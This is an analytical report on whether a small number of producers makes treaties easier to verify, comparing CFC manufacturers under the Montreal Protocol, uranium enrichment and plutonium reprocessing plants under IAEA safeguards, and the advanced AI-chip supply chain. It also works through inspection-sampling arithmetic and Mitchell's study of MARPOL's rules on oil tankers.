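# Few producers as a verification advantage: CFC manufacturers, uranium enrichment plants and advanced chip factories

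## What verification means and how the three goods are made

Treaties that limit or track the production of a physical good are often said to be easier to verify when few plants make it. If a dozen factories supply the world, inspectors can visit each one, measure its output and compare it with what the treaty allows. They cannot visit every source when the good comes from millions of farms, boilers and exhaust pipes, so compliance with a production limit has to be judged from estimates.

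The claim concerns three goods. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Enriched uranium and separated plutonium are the materials at the core of nuclear weapons. AI chips are processors designed for the large parallel calculations used to train and run AI systems. Treaties already cover CFCs and nuclear material, but not AI chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes the same argument for chips in *Verification of Frontier AI*, saying that because so few companies can make and run advanced computing hardware, a system of checks would need the agreement of only a small number of players.

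### Monitoring and assessing

Verification is an outside check on whether a party keeps a commitment. Governments want it because keeping a promise to hold back puts a country at a disadvantage if rivals secretly break theirs. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of verification as giving each country confidence that the others are upholding a shared commitment, so that it can pursue that commitment more readily.

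Owen Greene (1994), in *On Verifiability, and How it Could Matter for International Environmental Agreements*, splits verification into two steps. Monitoring is observing or measuring the activity or substance the commitment covers. Assessing is comparing the result with the commitment and judging whether, and how far, the party has kept it. Verification can fail at either step. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer obliged its members to take "appropriate" measures without saying which. Even perfect figures on every chemical plant would not have shown whether a country was complying, because there was no specific commitment to compare them with.

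The number of plants matters a good deal for monitoring but hardly at all for assessment. Greene observes that a large, fixed factory complex is nearly always easier to monitor than small or movable items. He also lists factors unrelated to the good itself, such as whether a country already has reliable measuring systems and how open its society is. On assessment, he notes that a ban is usually easier to verify than a ceiling. For example, it is simpler to establish whether any nuclear waste went into the sea than whether the amount stayed within a limit. A short list of producers is therefore one advantage among several, and a carelessly drafted agreement can lose it.

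Negotiators also have to decide at which stage between raw material and final use the rule will apply. This stage, called the point of regulation, need not be where the harm happens. Greene gives the example of oil that tankers deliberately release at sea. Nobody can watch every ship for discharges, but inspectors can check how a ship is built, so rules on tanker design may achieve more than rules on discharges. The argument from few producers is similarly that the rule should apply at whichever stage has the fewest plants, on the assumption that the harm cannot occur without the good those plants make.

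### CFCs

CFCs are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemical plants make the two most widely used, CFC-11 and CFC-12, by reacting carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride. The plants sell them to manufacturers, who use them as coolant in refrigerators and air conditioners, as propellant in spray cans, and to form the bubbles in plastic foam. The CFCs escape into the air immediately from a spray can and over years from a refrigerator. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), a report for the US Department of Energy, gives 1987 production of the two compounds as 806,476 metric tons. That figure covers only the companies that reported to the chemical industry's trade association, and leaves out the Soviet Union and China.

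In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. The ozone layer shields the Earth's surface from about 99 per cent of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, according to *Saving the Planet by Degrees* (2021) by the campaign group EIA. In 1985 British researchers reported a heavy seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments concluded the Montreal Protocol two years later, and it came into force on 1 January 1989. It originally required a freeze on the main CFCs at 1986 levels, followed by a cut to half those levels. Its members then tightened the schedule, requiring developed countries to phase out the main CFCs by 1996 (DeSombre, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, 2000) and giving developing countries longer.

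The damage comes from release, but McDonald explains that the Protocol limited production because users were so scattered that monitoring them would have been extremely difficult. Less than 2 per cent of the chemicals escaped during manufacture, and the rest escaped during use, testing and disposal. Negotiators therefore limited what each country produced, consumed and traded, and defined consumption so that it could be calculated from production and trade figures without counting equipment such as refrigerators. This reasoning supports monitoring factories only if they are less dispersed than users, as CFC factories were. DeSombre adds that the chemicals were specific and entirely man-made, with a more limited range of uses than later environmental problems are likely to involve. These features also helped, and would have done so even if there had been more producers.

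### Enriched uranium and separated plutonium

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and each has its own production route.

Mills crush mined uranium ore and extract a uranium oxide powder, which conversion plants turn into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, nowadays mostly by spinning the gas in long series of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent. The same type of centrifuge can produce both, so the existence of an enrichment plant does not show what its owner intends, and inspectors have to check what goes in and what comes out.

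Plutonium is made in reactors, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays inside the intensely radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid and separates the plutonium chemically. The owner can then mix it into new reactor fuel or put it into a weapon. On both routes, the material becomes usable in a bomb at the enrichment or reprocessing plants, and there are far fewer of these than of other places that handle uranium, such as mines, mills, reactors and fuel stores.

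The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks on their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty sets no ceiling on how much uranium a country may enrich or how much plutonium it may separate, but it limits the purpose, and inspectors track the material to check that it stays in peaceful use. In Greene's terms the prohibition on acquiring weapons is a plain ban, but the production that inspectors monitor remains legal, so they cannot treat the mere presence of a centrifuge as a violation. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises do not have to accept the same checks, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

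### AI chips

The case for limiting or tracking AI chips is newer and far more contested. Its proponents fear catastrophic harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine eight sets of proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them, and find that such agreements would rest largely on control of hardware. Data and algorithms are hard to control because they can move between computers in a moment, whereas chips are physical objects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that training a frontier system takes a great many chips, and that the computation used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

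Production of an AI chip begins with lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, which print extremely fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A chip factory, or fab, uses these machines to form the processor's circuits on a silicon wafer. The Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of the fabs that work at the most advanced level. Memory makers separately produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips from which the processor can draw data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one AI chip. After testing, other firms build the chips into servers for data centres, where thousands of chips work together on a single calculation.

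No treaty limits or tracks any of these steps, though several governments have made other arrangements about chips. In November 2026 the United States and nine partner countries signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains. It deals with theft, smuggling and economic coercion, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). An opinion article in a Hong Kong newspaper, The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, calls the initiative behind it a non-binding political declaration. China did not sign, and VOA's list of the ten signatories does not include the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, home of TSMC.

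The United States also restricts chip exports under its own law. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers fabs and the firms that package and test chips, as the law firm Holland & Knight describes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But licensing an export does not verify what happens to the chip afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls presuppose some way of confirming who uses a chip after the sale, and for what, but do not provide one. It is also unclear whether a treaty is coming. On the day the rule took effect, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Because no agreement on chips has been concluded, the claim that having few producers makes verification easier is still a forecast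 in their case.

### The argument in seven premises

"Few producers, therefore easy to check" leaves out most of the steps. Written out, the argument needs seven premises:

1. **Producers are few.** At some stage of the chain only a small number of plants make the good. The answer can change with the stage, and with whether one counts plants, companies or countries.
2. **Fewer sites are easier to check.** This sounds self-evident, but Greene's remark about large, fixed factories is about size and permanence. A country could have hundreds of large, fixed factories, so the effect of number needs an argument of its own.
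3. **Their output can be measured.** How exactly depends on how little of the good does harm. The IAEA's threshold for plutonium, the approximate amount from which a weapon cannot be ruled out, is 8 kg. An error of that size would vanish in the yearly output of a CFC plant.
4. **Production elsewhere would be noticed.** Accurate books at every declared plant, meaning every plant that a government has reported to the inspectors, prove little if another plant is running in secret.
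5. **Goods already made can be tracked or do not matter.** Inspectors at the factory gate lose sight of the good once a buyer takes it away. By the late 1990s illegal trade made up 20 per cent of the world's trade in CFCs, according to EIA's *International regulation of ozone and climate under the Montreal Protocol*.
6. **Producers and their governments accept checks.** With few producers, few have to agree. By the same token a single refusal can remove a large part of world output from view.
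7. **The concentration lasts as long as the treaty needs it.** A treaty may have to work for decades, and high prices or export bans give outsiders a reason to build plants of their own.

A piece of bookkeeping shows how these fit together. At any moment, the amount of the good outside the treaty's control is the sum of three quantities:

*uncontrolled amount = old stock that nobody has located + output diverted from declared plants + output of undeclared plants*

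Inspecting the known producers reduces only the diverted output. Having few producers and measurable output makes inspection easier, but this only helps limit diversion. Even with flawless inspections, the total can be high if secret production goes unnoticed or a large stock existed before the treaty began.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem for AI similarly, separating the control of new chips from the search for existing ones. They add a task that is missing from the sum above, which is making sure that nobody uses a chip in a monitored data centre for something the agreement forbids. That task matters much more for some of the goods than for others. Almost every tonne of CFC eventually reaches the air unless someone destroys it or uses it up making another chemical, so a count of production is close to a count of the eventual damage. By contrast, a kilogram of enriched uranium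 may only ever be used as reactor fuel. An AI chip can run a weather model one week and a prohibited training run the next, and even a perfect record of where the chip came from would not show which it was running.

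## How many producers there are, and what to count

The first premise, that producers are few, can be checked by counting, but the result depends on whether one counts companies, plants, sites or countries. One company can own plants in several countries, and one site can hold several plants. Market-share figures usually describe companies, while inspectors visit sites and a treaty binds governments. A good made by only a few companies may therefore still require inspections at many sites.

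### CFCs

The usual figure for CFC producers is about a dozen, which can be tested against the industry's own survey. Manufacturers of CFC-11 and CFC-12 sent their output figures to an accounting firm, which added them up for the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body in Washington. The firm did not verify the companies' figures. The association passed the results to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Governments later reported their own figures under the Montreal Protocol, but McDonald notes that these stayed strictly confidential, so the industry survey remained one of the few public sources.

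The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) lists 20 companies (FC-11 and FC-12 are also called CFC-11 and CFC-12). Union Carbide had stopped production in 1977, which leaves 19. Five of these were American and four Japanese. West Germany, Britain and France had two each, and the Netherlands, Italy, Canada and Australia had one each. Du Pont Canada is listed separately from the American DuPont, so there were at most 18 independent groups.

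A dozen is therefore too low for the world, though it is close for the United States and Western Europe, which had 13 of the 19 firms. By McDonald's figures, plants in the European Economic Community made 376,000 metric tons of the two compounds in 1987, and plants in the United States made 242,000. Together they made about 77 per cent of the output of all reporting companies.

Counting by parent company hides much of the geographic spread of production. Under the 19 producers, the 1981 list names 14 subsidiaries and joint ventures that also reported production, in countries such as Mexico, Spain, Greece and Venezuela. That makes 33 producing companies in at least 15 countries. The number of plants may have been higher, but the survey did not count them.

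DuPont, the clearest case, made nearly 25 per cent of the world's CFCs when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. But in 1981 DuPont companies were producing in six countries: the United States, Canada, the Netherlands, Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. Checking that one firm's output would have required the cooperation of six governments. Brazil, where the German firm Hoechst also had a subsidiary, is not among the Protocol's signatories and members in McDonald's list of June 1989.

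The survey also left out the Soviet bloc, China and some Indian and Argentine firms. The association estimated what they made:

- For the **Soviet Union**, it started from published figures for 1968 to 1975, which showed growth of 18 per cent a year, and assumed that growth had continued at the same rate.
- For **Eastern Europe**, it assumed 15 per cent of Soviet output.
- For **India**, it used earlier data on two companies, which gave about 1,300 metric tons in 1981.
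- For **Argentina**, it counted nothing beyond DuPont's subsidiary, because the two other producers had closed in 1979.
- For **China**, it assumed zero.

On these assumptions, the reporting companies made about 84 per cent of the world's CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1981. The Soviet bloc made nearly all the rest, and India made less than 0.2 per cent of the total.

The estimate of the Soviet share is unreliable. The same method gives the bloc about 6 per cent in 1975, the last year with published data, and the rise to 16 per cent six years later comes largely from compounding the assumed growth rate. The previous edition of the survey, *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981), had averaged the reporting companies' guesses about output in those countries. It put the countries' total production of CFC-11 up to 1980 at 484 million pounds. A year later the association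 put the same total at about 253 million. Its estimate for CFC-12 rose from 789 million pounds to 1,164 million. The industry therefore knew who the large Western producers were and had their figures to the nearest hundred thousand pounds, but its estimates for all other producers could change by about half between editions.

In 1981 the association was still trying to estimate China's output and expected any correction to be minor. But China's production grew during the 1990s.

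The number of firms can also change while the plants stay the same. McDonald names seven American makers of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, which the Protocol also limits). Five of them match the American producers in the 1981 survey. One of the five, Racon, had just been bought by Atochem, a subsidiary of the French oil company Elf Aquitaine, and Elf had also made an offer for Pennwalt, the third-largest American producer. If that purchase went through, two American producers would belong to one French group, but inspectors would have the same number of factories to visit.

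The count also depends on which chemicals the treaty covers. The industry survey covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12. In Japan, nearly half of the CFCs that manufacturers shipped in 1986 were CFC-113, a solvent that electronics firms used to clean circuit boards. The Protocol limited CFC-113 too, so a list based only on the survey could have missed an important producer.

### Enrichment and reprocessing plants

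For nuclear material, there is a public list of individual sites. Friess, Kütt and colleagues compile it in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. It includes 19 operating enrichment sites in 11 countries. Russia and China have four each, Pakistan and the United States two each, and Brazil, France, Germany, India, the Netherlands, North Korea and the United Kingdom one each.

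Iran had two more, at Natanz and Fordow, which were expanding when the panel collected its data in early 2024. Any count for 2025 or 2026 that includes them needs a warning, because armed attacks have since hit Iran's safeguarded facilities. In November 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran of its duty to report on the affected sites and the material there (IAEA, 2026).

Counted by company, enrichment is far more concentrated than the CFC industry was. The capacities in the panel's table add up to a world total of about 66 million separative work units a year (the unit measures the effort of separating uranium-235 from uranium-238). Russia's four sites have about 44 per cent of this capacity. Urenco, a European company, has 27 per cent, China's state company 18 per cent and France's Orano 11 per cent. Together, these four producers hold more than 99 per cent of the total.

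That figure is nearly useless for the treaty's purpose. The remaining fraction of a per cent includes plants in India, Pakistan and North Korea, three countries that have nuclear weapons. North Korea's known plant at Yongbyon has at most 0.03 per cent of world capacity, but Friess and colleagues cite independent estimates that the country could have accumulated between 300 and 1,700 kg of highly enriched uranium by 2024. A supplier too small to affect the price of reactor fuel can still enrich enough uranium for weapons. It is reasonable to concentrate on the largest CFC producers, because damage to the ozone layer rises with tonnage, but nuclear inspectors cannot ignore small producers.

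Reprocessing involves fewer countries. The panel lists 12 plants in operation: four in India, two in France, and one each in China, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states, and eight of them own all 12 plants. The ninth, the United Kingdom, closed its last large reprocessing plant in 2022. The two French plants have about two-thirds of the design capacity. Five more plants were complete, starting up or approaching operation when the panel compiled its table, including Japan's long-delayed plant at Rokkasho and two in China, so the total could reach 17 within a few years.

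The total also depends on what counts as one plant. The two French plants share a site at La Hague, and the IAEA gives them a single entry in its list. The choice matters more for China. The panel's table shows three large Chinese centrifuge sites, but Zhang (2026), using satellite images, finds 13 separate large plants on them, with five at Lanzhou, five at Hanzhong and three at Emeishan. There is also a pilot plant a few kilometres from the main Emeishan site. Counting all 14 separately would raise the world total from 19 to 30. Three more large plants were due to start as early as late 2026, one of them at a new site 4.7 km from the existing Hanzhong site.

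New companies are also planning to enter the business. In the United States, which had two operating sites, Orano plans a plant in Tennessee, BWXT a pilot plant in the same state and Global Laser Enrichment a plant in Kentucky, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. Elsewhere, most of the growth is at existing sites. Urenco, for example, is enlarging its plants in the Netherlands and Germany, so inspectors will have more machines to monitor there but no new sites.

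An annex to *The Annual Report for 2019* (2020) lists every facility under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of checks on nuclear material. Only six of the panel's 19 operating enrichment sites are on the list: Resende in Brazil, Hanzhong in China, Georges Besse II in France, Gronau in Germany, Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in the United Kingdom. Iran's two sites are also on it. The annex has 19 enrichment entries in total, but the match with the panel's count is a coincidence, because the entries include laboratories, pilot plants and sites that had closed.

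Those six have at most 36 per cent of world enrichment capacity. The true share is probably lower, since the single entry for Hanzhong may not cover all five plants there. Of the 12 operating reprocessing plants, only the two at La Hague were on the list. India has four of the others and has decided to keep all of them closed to IAEA inspectors.

The comparison is between a 2019 list and plants operating in 2024, and one of the missing American sites began production only in 2023. The pattern has probably not changed much, though, because it follows from the legal position. Leaving aside North Korea, the 12 operating enrichment sites missing from the list are all in recognised nuclear-weapon states (Russia, China and the United States) or in countries outside the treaty (India and Pakistan). The identity of the producer matters little here, since the agency's list includes Urenco's German,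 Dutch and British plants but not its American one.

The short list of enrichment and reprocessing plants also understates the inspectors' workload, because the IAEA still has to follow nuclear material through all the other stages. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and "locations outside facilities", places that hold only small amounts of nuclear material. The 2019 annex covers about 700 facilities, 30 of them enrichment or reprocessing plants. Japan alone had 125, nine of them of the two sensitive types. The rest were mostly reactors, fuel factories and stores.

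### AI chips

The AI chip supply chain has an even narrower stage, one step before the chips are made. ASML is the only company that sells EUV lithography machines, and it sold 44 of them in 2024. The machines are very large, specialists have to install and maintain them, and only a handful of chipmakers buy them. Someone could list every new EUV machine in the world in a spreadsheet, which was never possible for tonnes of CFCs. The list would show where advanced chips could be made, but not how many a fab had produced.

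At the next step, three companies were making the most advanced processors in volume in 2025: TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. By common estimates, TSMC had about 90 per cent of this market. Its share of AI chips was probably no lower, because competing designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Google all had their main AI processors made there. An inspector would therefore find one manufacturer behind products that buyers see as coming from several suppliers.

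TSMC's production was also concentrated geographically, though less so than before. The company made Nvidia's Blackwell processors at its large complex in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and in 2025 it started making them in Arizona as well. Each of these sites is a group of fab buildings, so it is hard to decide what counts as one plant, as it was for Lanzhou and La Hague. TSMC's newest process, called 2-nanometre, went into volume production in late 2025 at two other Taiwanese sites, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. The number of sites that matter therefore changes with each generation of chips.

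Three companies supplied nearly all high-bandwidth memory in 2025: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Packaging was spreading faster. TSMC dominated the type used for AI chips but could not meet demand, so it more than doubled its capacity in 2024, planned to double it again in 2025, and passed some of the work to outside firms such as ASE and Amkor. If a treaty counted finished AI chips at the packaging stage, inspectors would have to cover more sites than TSMC has advanced fabs.

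All of these figures describe a supply chain that China can use only in part. Export controls keep EUV machines out of the country, but the Chinese manufacturer SMIC still makes AI processors for Huawei with older lithography machines, which print less finely and need more steps to achieve a similar pattern. ASML and Nikon of Japan both sell these older machines, and many were already in Chinese fabs. SMIC's processors are less advanced, and it has made far fewer of them than TSMC has made for its customers. But a treaty that defined an AI chip by its computing power would cover them, while a check based on EUV machines would miss them. As with CFC-113, the number of producers can depend on how the controlled good is defined.

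### The counts side by side

The figures come from different years, and the ones for chips are likely to date fastest.

| Good | What is counted | Count | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 and CFC-12 | Producers in the industry survey | 19 | 1981 |
| | The same, with subsidiaries and joint ventures | 33 | 1981 |
| | Share of world output made by those companies | about 84% (estimate) | 1981 |
| All CFCs | Share of the largest firm, DuPont | nearly 25% | 1987 |
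| CFCs and halons | Producers in the United States | 7 | 1989 |
| Enriched uranium | Operating sites, without Iran | 19, in 11 countries | 2024 |
| | Producers with over 99% of capacity | 4 | 2024 |
| | Operating sites on the IAEA's list | 6 of 19 | sites 2024, list 2019 |
| Separated plutonium | Operating reprocessing plants | 12, in 8 countries | 2024 |
| | Operating plants on the IAEA's list | 2 of 12 | plants 2024, list 2019 |
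| All nuclear material | Facilities and other locations where the IAEA works | over 1,300 | 2024 |
| AI chips | Suppliers of EUV machines | 1 | 2025 |
| | EUV machines sold in the year | 44 | 2024 |
| | Makers of the most advanced processors | 3 | 2025 |
| | TSMC's share of those processors | about 90% (estimate) | 2025 |
| | Makers of nearly all high-bandwidth memory | 3 | 2025 |

The stage with the fewest producers differs for each good. For CFCs it was the chemical plants that made the controlled substance, so the number of producers was also the number of things to measure. For nuclear material it is the enrichment or reprocessing plants. For AI chips it is the supply of EUV machines, which only ASML makes. That single supplier is the most striking number in the table, but it is also the furthest removed from what a treaty would limit, so checks at ASML would have to be combined with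 checks at the fabs.

Company counts are the least reliable guide to how much work verification involves. DuPont and Urenco each count as one producer, although DuPont operated under six governments and Urenco under four. Company counts also give the most weight to the largest suppliers. That suits CFCs, and may suit AI chips if only very large numbers of chips are dangerous, but it does not suit enriched uranium.

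For chips, the number of governments is small, but the most important fabs are in Taiwan, which most countries do not recognise as a state and which could not easily join a treaty in its own name. This need not rule out inspection, since the IAEA was applying safeguards at 15 facilities in Taiwan in 2019, according to its annex for that year.

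## Why fewer sites make checking easier

The argument's second premise is that a short list of plants makes inspectors' work easier. Otherwise, the list would not help a treaty. Negotiators can apply the rule at the stage of production with the fewest plants, and inspectors can then visit a large share of them, perhaps all.

### Choosing where the rule applies

To control CFCs, governments could have limited the carbon tetrachloride that plants use to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, the CFCs themselves, the refrigerators and spray cans that contain them, or the venting of gas from scrapped refrigerators.

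The United States first tried restricting how CFCs were used. In 1974 more than half of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 used in the country went into spray cans, and in 1978 two federal agencies banned nearly all of those uses. A handful of other countries followed, some only in part. In McDonald's figures, output from the companies in the industry survey peaked at 812,522 metric tons in 1974, fell below 600,000 in 1982 and had nearly regained its peak by 1987, mainly because other countries and other applications were using more. This shows the weakness of regulating one application at a time, because producers remain free to sell to all the others. It is not a clean test of rules on use, though, since so few countries joined the ban.

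The Montreal Protocol limited production and consumption instead. McDonald, writing two years after the negotiations and citing no record of them, attributed this choice to users being too dispersed to monitor. The treaty's definitions fit that explanation well. Production means the amount made minus the amount destroyed by approved methods. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. The treaty weights each chemical by how much ozone it can destroy relative to CFC-11, so a tonne of CFC-12 counts as 1.0 and a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8.

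Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, imports 20 tonnes of CFC-12 and exports 30 tonnes of CFC-11. Its production level is 100 + (50 × 0.8) = 140, and its consumption level is 140 + 20 − 30 = 130. The calculation needs only figures from factories and customs posts.

The Protocol's limits applied to the total for all five CFCs, so producers could make more of one if they made less of another. A complete figure for CFC-11 alone would therefore not have shown whether a country was complying. The Protocol also let members transfer production rights to each other, so a company with plants in several countries could close those that had become uneconomic and make the permitted amount elsewhere. This meant the number of sites could shrink as the limits tightened.

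Moving the rule closer to the raw material does not always help. A limit on carbon tetrachloride would also have restricted its other uses, and would have missed CFC-113, which is made from different ingredients. Greene points out that governments can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from the amount and carbon content of the fuel burned, without measuring at every chimney, but only because they agree on how fuel use relates to emissions. Proposals to regulate carbon at the mine or well rely on the same relationship. CFC production was a good point to regulate because there were few plants and because nearly everything they made would later escape.

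### The arithmetic of inspection

Suppose a treaty covers N sites, inspectors visit n of them at random in a year, and r of the sites are breaking the rules. Any one violator escapes a visit with probability 1 − n/N. The probability that all r violators escape is about (1 − n/N)^r, which gives:

*chance of visiting at least one violator ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^r*

The exact chance is very slightly higher when there are several violators, because visits that miss one violator all go to the other sites, which include the remaining violators.

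| Sites (N) | Visits (n) | Violators (r) | Chance of visiting at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 240 | 1 | about 5% |
| 5,000 | 240 | 10 | about 39% |
| 5,000 | 240 | 100 | about 99% |

Inspecting a sample of sites works well for detecting widespread cheating but poorly for finding a single violator. To have a 95 per cent chance of reaching one violator among 5,000 sites, inspectors would have to visit 4,750 of them. Repeated sampling improves the odds only slowly. If the same site cheats for ten years and inspectors draw a new small sample each year, their chance of reaching it at least once in that time is about 39 per cent.

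The figures of 5,000 sites and 240 visits are close to the real ones for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects civilian chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention to check that nobody is using them to make weapons. In the years before the Covid pandemic, it carried out about 240 such inspections a year, and roughly 5,000 sites were open to inspection.

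The OPCW often inspects the few dozen facilities that handle the most dangerous chemicals, but it only samples the more than 4,000 plants that make ordinary organic chemicals. Some of these plants have equipment that could also make weapons. They received about 170 visits a year between them, so a typical plant could expect one roughly every 25 years. The Convention also limits inspections of lower-risk plants to 20 a year in any one country, so in a country with 1,000 such plants, the chance of a visit to any particular one cannot exceed 2 per cent a year.

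Inspectors may also miss a violation at a plant they visit. Lower-risk plants get five days' notice, and the inspection normally lasts no more than a day. Suppose inspectors notice a violation only one time in ten. Among 5,000 sites, the chance of catching a lone violator in a year then falls from about 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If the same 240 visits went to 12 sites, each would get 20, and the chance of catching the violator would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. That assumes the visits are independent, which is optimistic, because false records that deceive one team may well deceive the next. Still, being able to visit each site repeatedly is probably worth more than being able to reach every site once.

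These odds also affect whether anyone tries to cheat. Greene argues that a higher chance of exposure strengthens the incentive to comply. For a violator who cares only about money, cheating is unprofitable when the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. If that chance is 88 per cent, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough, but at 5 per cent the penalty has to be about 20 times the gain, and few treaties can impose a penalty near that size on a government.

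### Large plants and large violations

The comparison so far unfairly favours the short list, because it compares one violator among 12 plants with one among 5,000. If both groups make the same total and the plants within each group are equal in size, each plant makes 8.3 per cent of the total in the group of 12 and 0.02 per cent in the group of 5,000. A single missed violation can then be about 417 times as large in the smaller group.

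To match the violation at the single large plant, 417 of the small plants would have to cheat instead of one. With 240 visits and a one-in-ten chance of noticing anything on each visit to a cheating plant, inspectors would have about an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one of them, compared with 88 per cent for the large plant. The number of sites therefore hardly affects the odds of detecting a given amount of forbidden production.

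The number of sites greatly affects how much inspectors find. Catching the one large plant exposes the whole violation. If the production is spread across small plants, inspectors would visit about 20 violators and catch about two, and the other 415 would carry on unless the discovery led to a much wider search. A short list of sites is therefore most valuable when a treaty has to stop the forbidden production, or when even one violator is dangerous, as with nuclear material. If governments only want to know roughly how common cheating is, a random sample of a few hundred sites works quite well, provided that visits usually show whether a site is cheating.

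Concentration also makes violations rarer but larger. If every plant, large or small, had a 1 per cent chance of cheating in a given year, and plants decided independently, about 50 of 5,000 small plants would cheat each year, putting about 1 per cent of output in violation. With 12 large plants, there would be no cheating in 89 per cent of years, but in the rest at least 8.3 per cent of output would be in violation. The long-run average is 1 per cent in both cases. For ozone the average matters, but for a good that could do catastrophic harm in a single year, the rare large violation is worse.

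A large plant could also cheat with only a small part of its output. DuPont made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs in 1987. One per cent of its production would have been roughly 2,000 metric tons, more than the industry survey's estimate for all of India in 1981. Inspectors at a plant of that size could miss that much even if they were there every day, unless they could measure output to better than 1 per cent.

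### Oil tankers under two kinds of rule

The formula doesn't cover what a violation looks like or what happens to a violator who gets caught. The best evidence on those questions comes from shipping. Greene's tanker design example draws on political scientist Ronald Mitchell's *Regime design matters* (1994), which compared two sets of rules against the same kind of oil pollution.

The pollution came from routine operations. As Mitchell (1995) explains in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil Into the Ocean*, about 0.4 per cent of a tanker's cargo clings to the tanks after delivery, or about 400 tons on an average ship. Crews used to fill some of the empty tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out others with it, then pump the oily mixture overboard before reaching port. This put a million or more metric tons of oil into the sea each year, about twice as much as accidents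 did.

The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, known as MARPOL, sets three limits on these discharges:

- Within 50 miles of the coast, and in specially protected areas, a tanker may discharge only ballast that leaves no visible trace of oil. Aircraft and naval patrols look for slicks, and the country that detects one can prosecute.
- Farther out, a tanker may discharge at most 60 litres of oil per mile. Patrols check this too, but the case goes to the courts of the country where the ship is registered, its flag state.
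- On any one voyage in ballast, a tanker may discharge at most 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity. For a ship that carries 100,000 tons this is about 7 tons, instead of the 400 that used to cling to the tanks. Inspectors in oil-exporting countries can check it, because a tanker that arrives with clean tanks has almost certainly dumped more.

MARPOL also regulates equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never mixes with oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of seawater, which avoids producing oily water. Large tankers built before 1980 need one of the two systems, those built from 1980 to 1982 need segregated tanks, and later ones need both. Inspectors can check for the equipment during construction and later in any port. A country that finds it missing can prosecute and can also detain the ship.

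Mitchell found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rules. Both sets of rules bound the same countries over the same years, so the wealth or openness of the governments that signed them, or the technology of the period, cannot explain the difference. Most studies that compare treaties cannot rule out those explanations. According to Mitchell, countries also had strong economic incentives to violate both sets of rules, so the difference has to come from how the rules were designed.

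Judging by cost and industry support, one would have expected better compliance with the discharge limits than with the equipment rules. Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, while careful procedures at sea could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Oil companies supported the discharge limits, and most shipping states objected to the equipment rules. But the saving may not have reached the people who had to carry out the procedures. Mitchell notes that oil companies, as owners of the cargo, liked the voyage limit because it forced independent tanker owners to keep oil they would otherwise have dumped.

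Researchers have the same difficulty as inspectors. Anyone can establish whether a ship has segregated tanks, but illegal discharges on the open sea leave much less evidence, so any estimate of how often crews obeyed the limits is less certain than the figure for equipment. This uncertainty affects the size of the gap between the two more than its direction.

### Whether numbers explain the result

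In the tanker study, the number of tankers was the same under both rules, but the number of opportunities to cheat fell. A ship that makes ten voyages a year for 20 years has 200 opportunities to discharge too much oil and only one, when it is built, to leave out the ballast tanks. The study is therefore not evidence for having few sites, even though there are fewer shipyards and ports than places in the ocean where a captain can open a valve.

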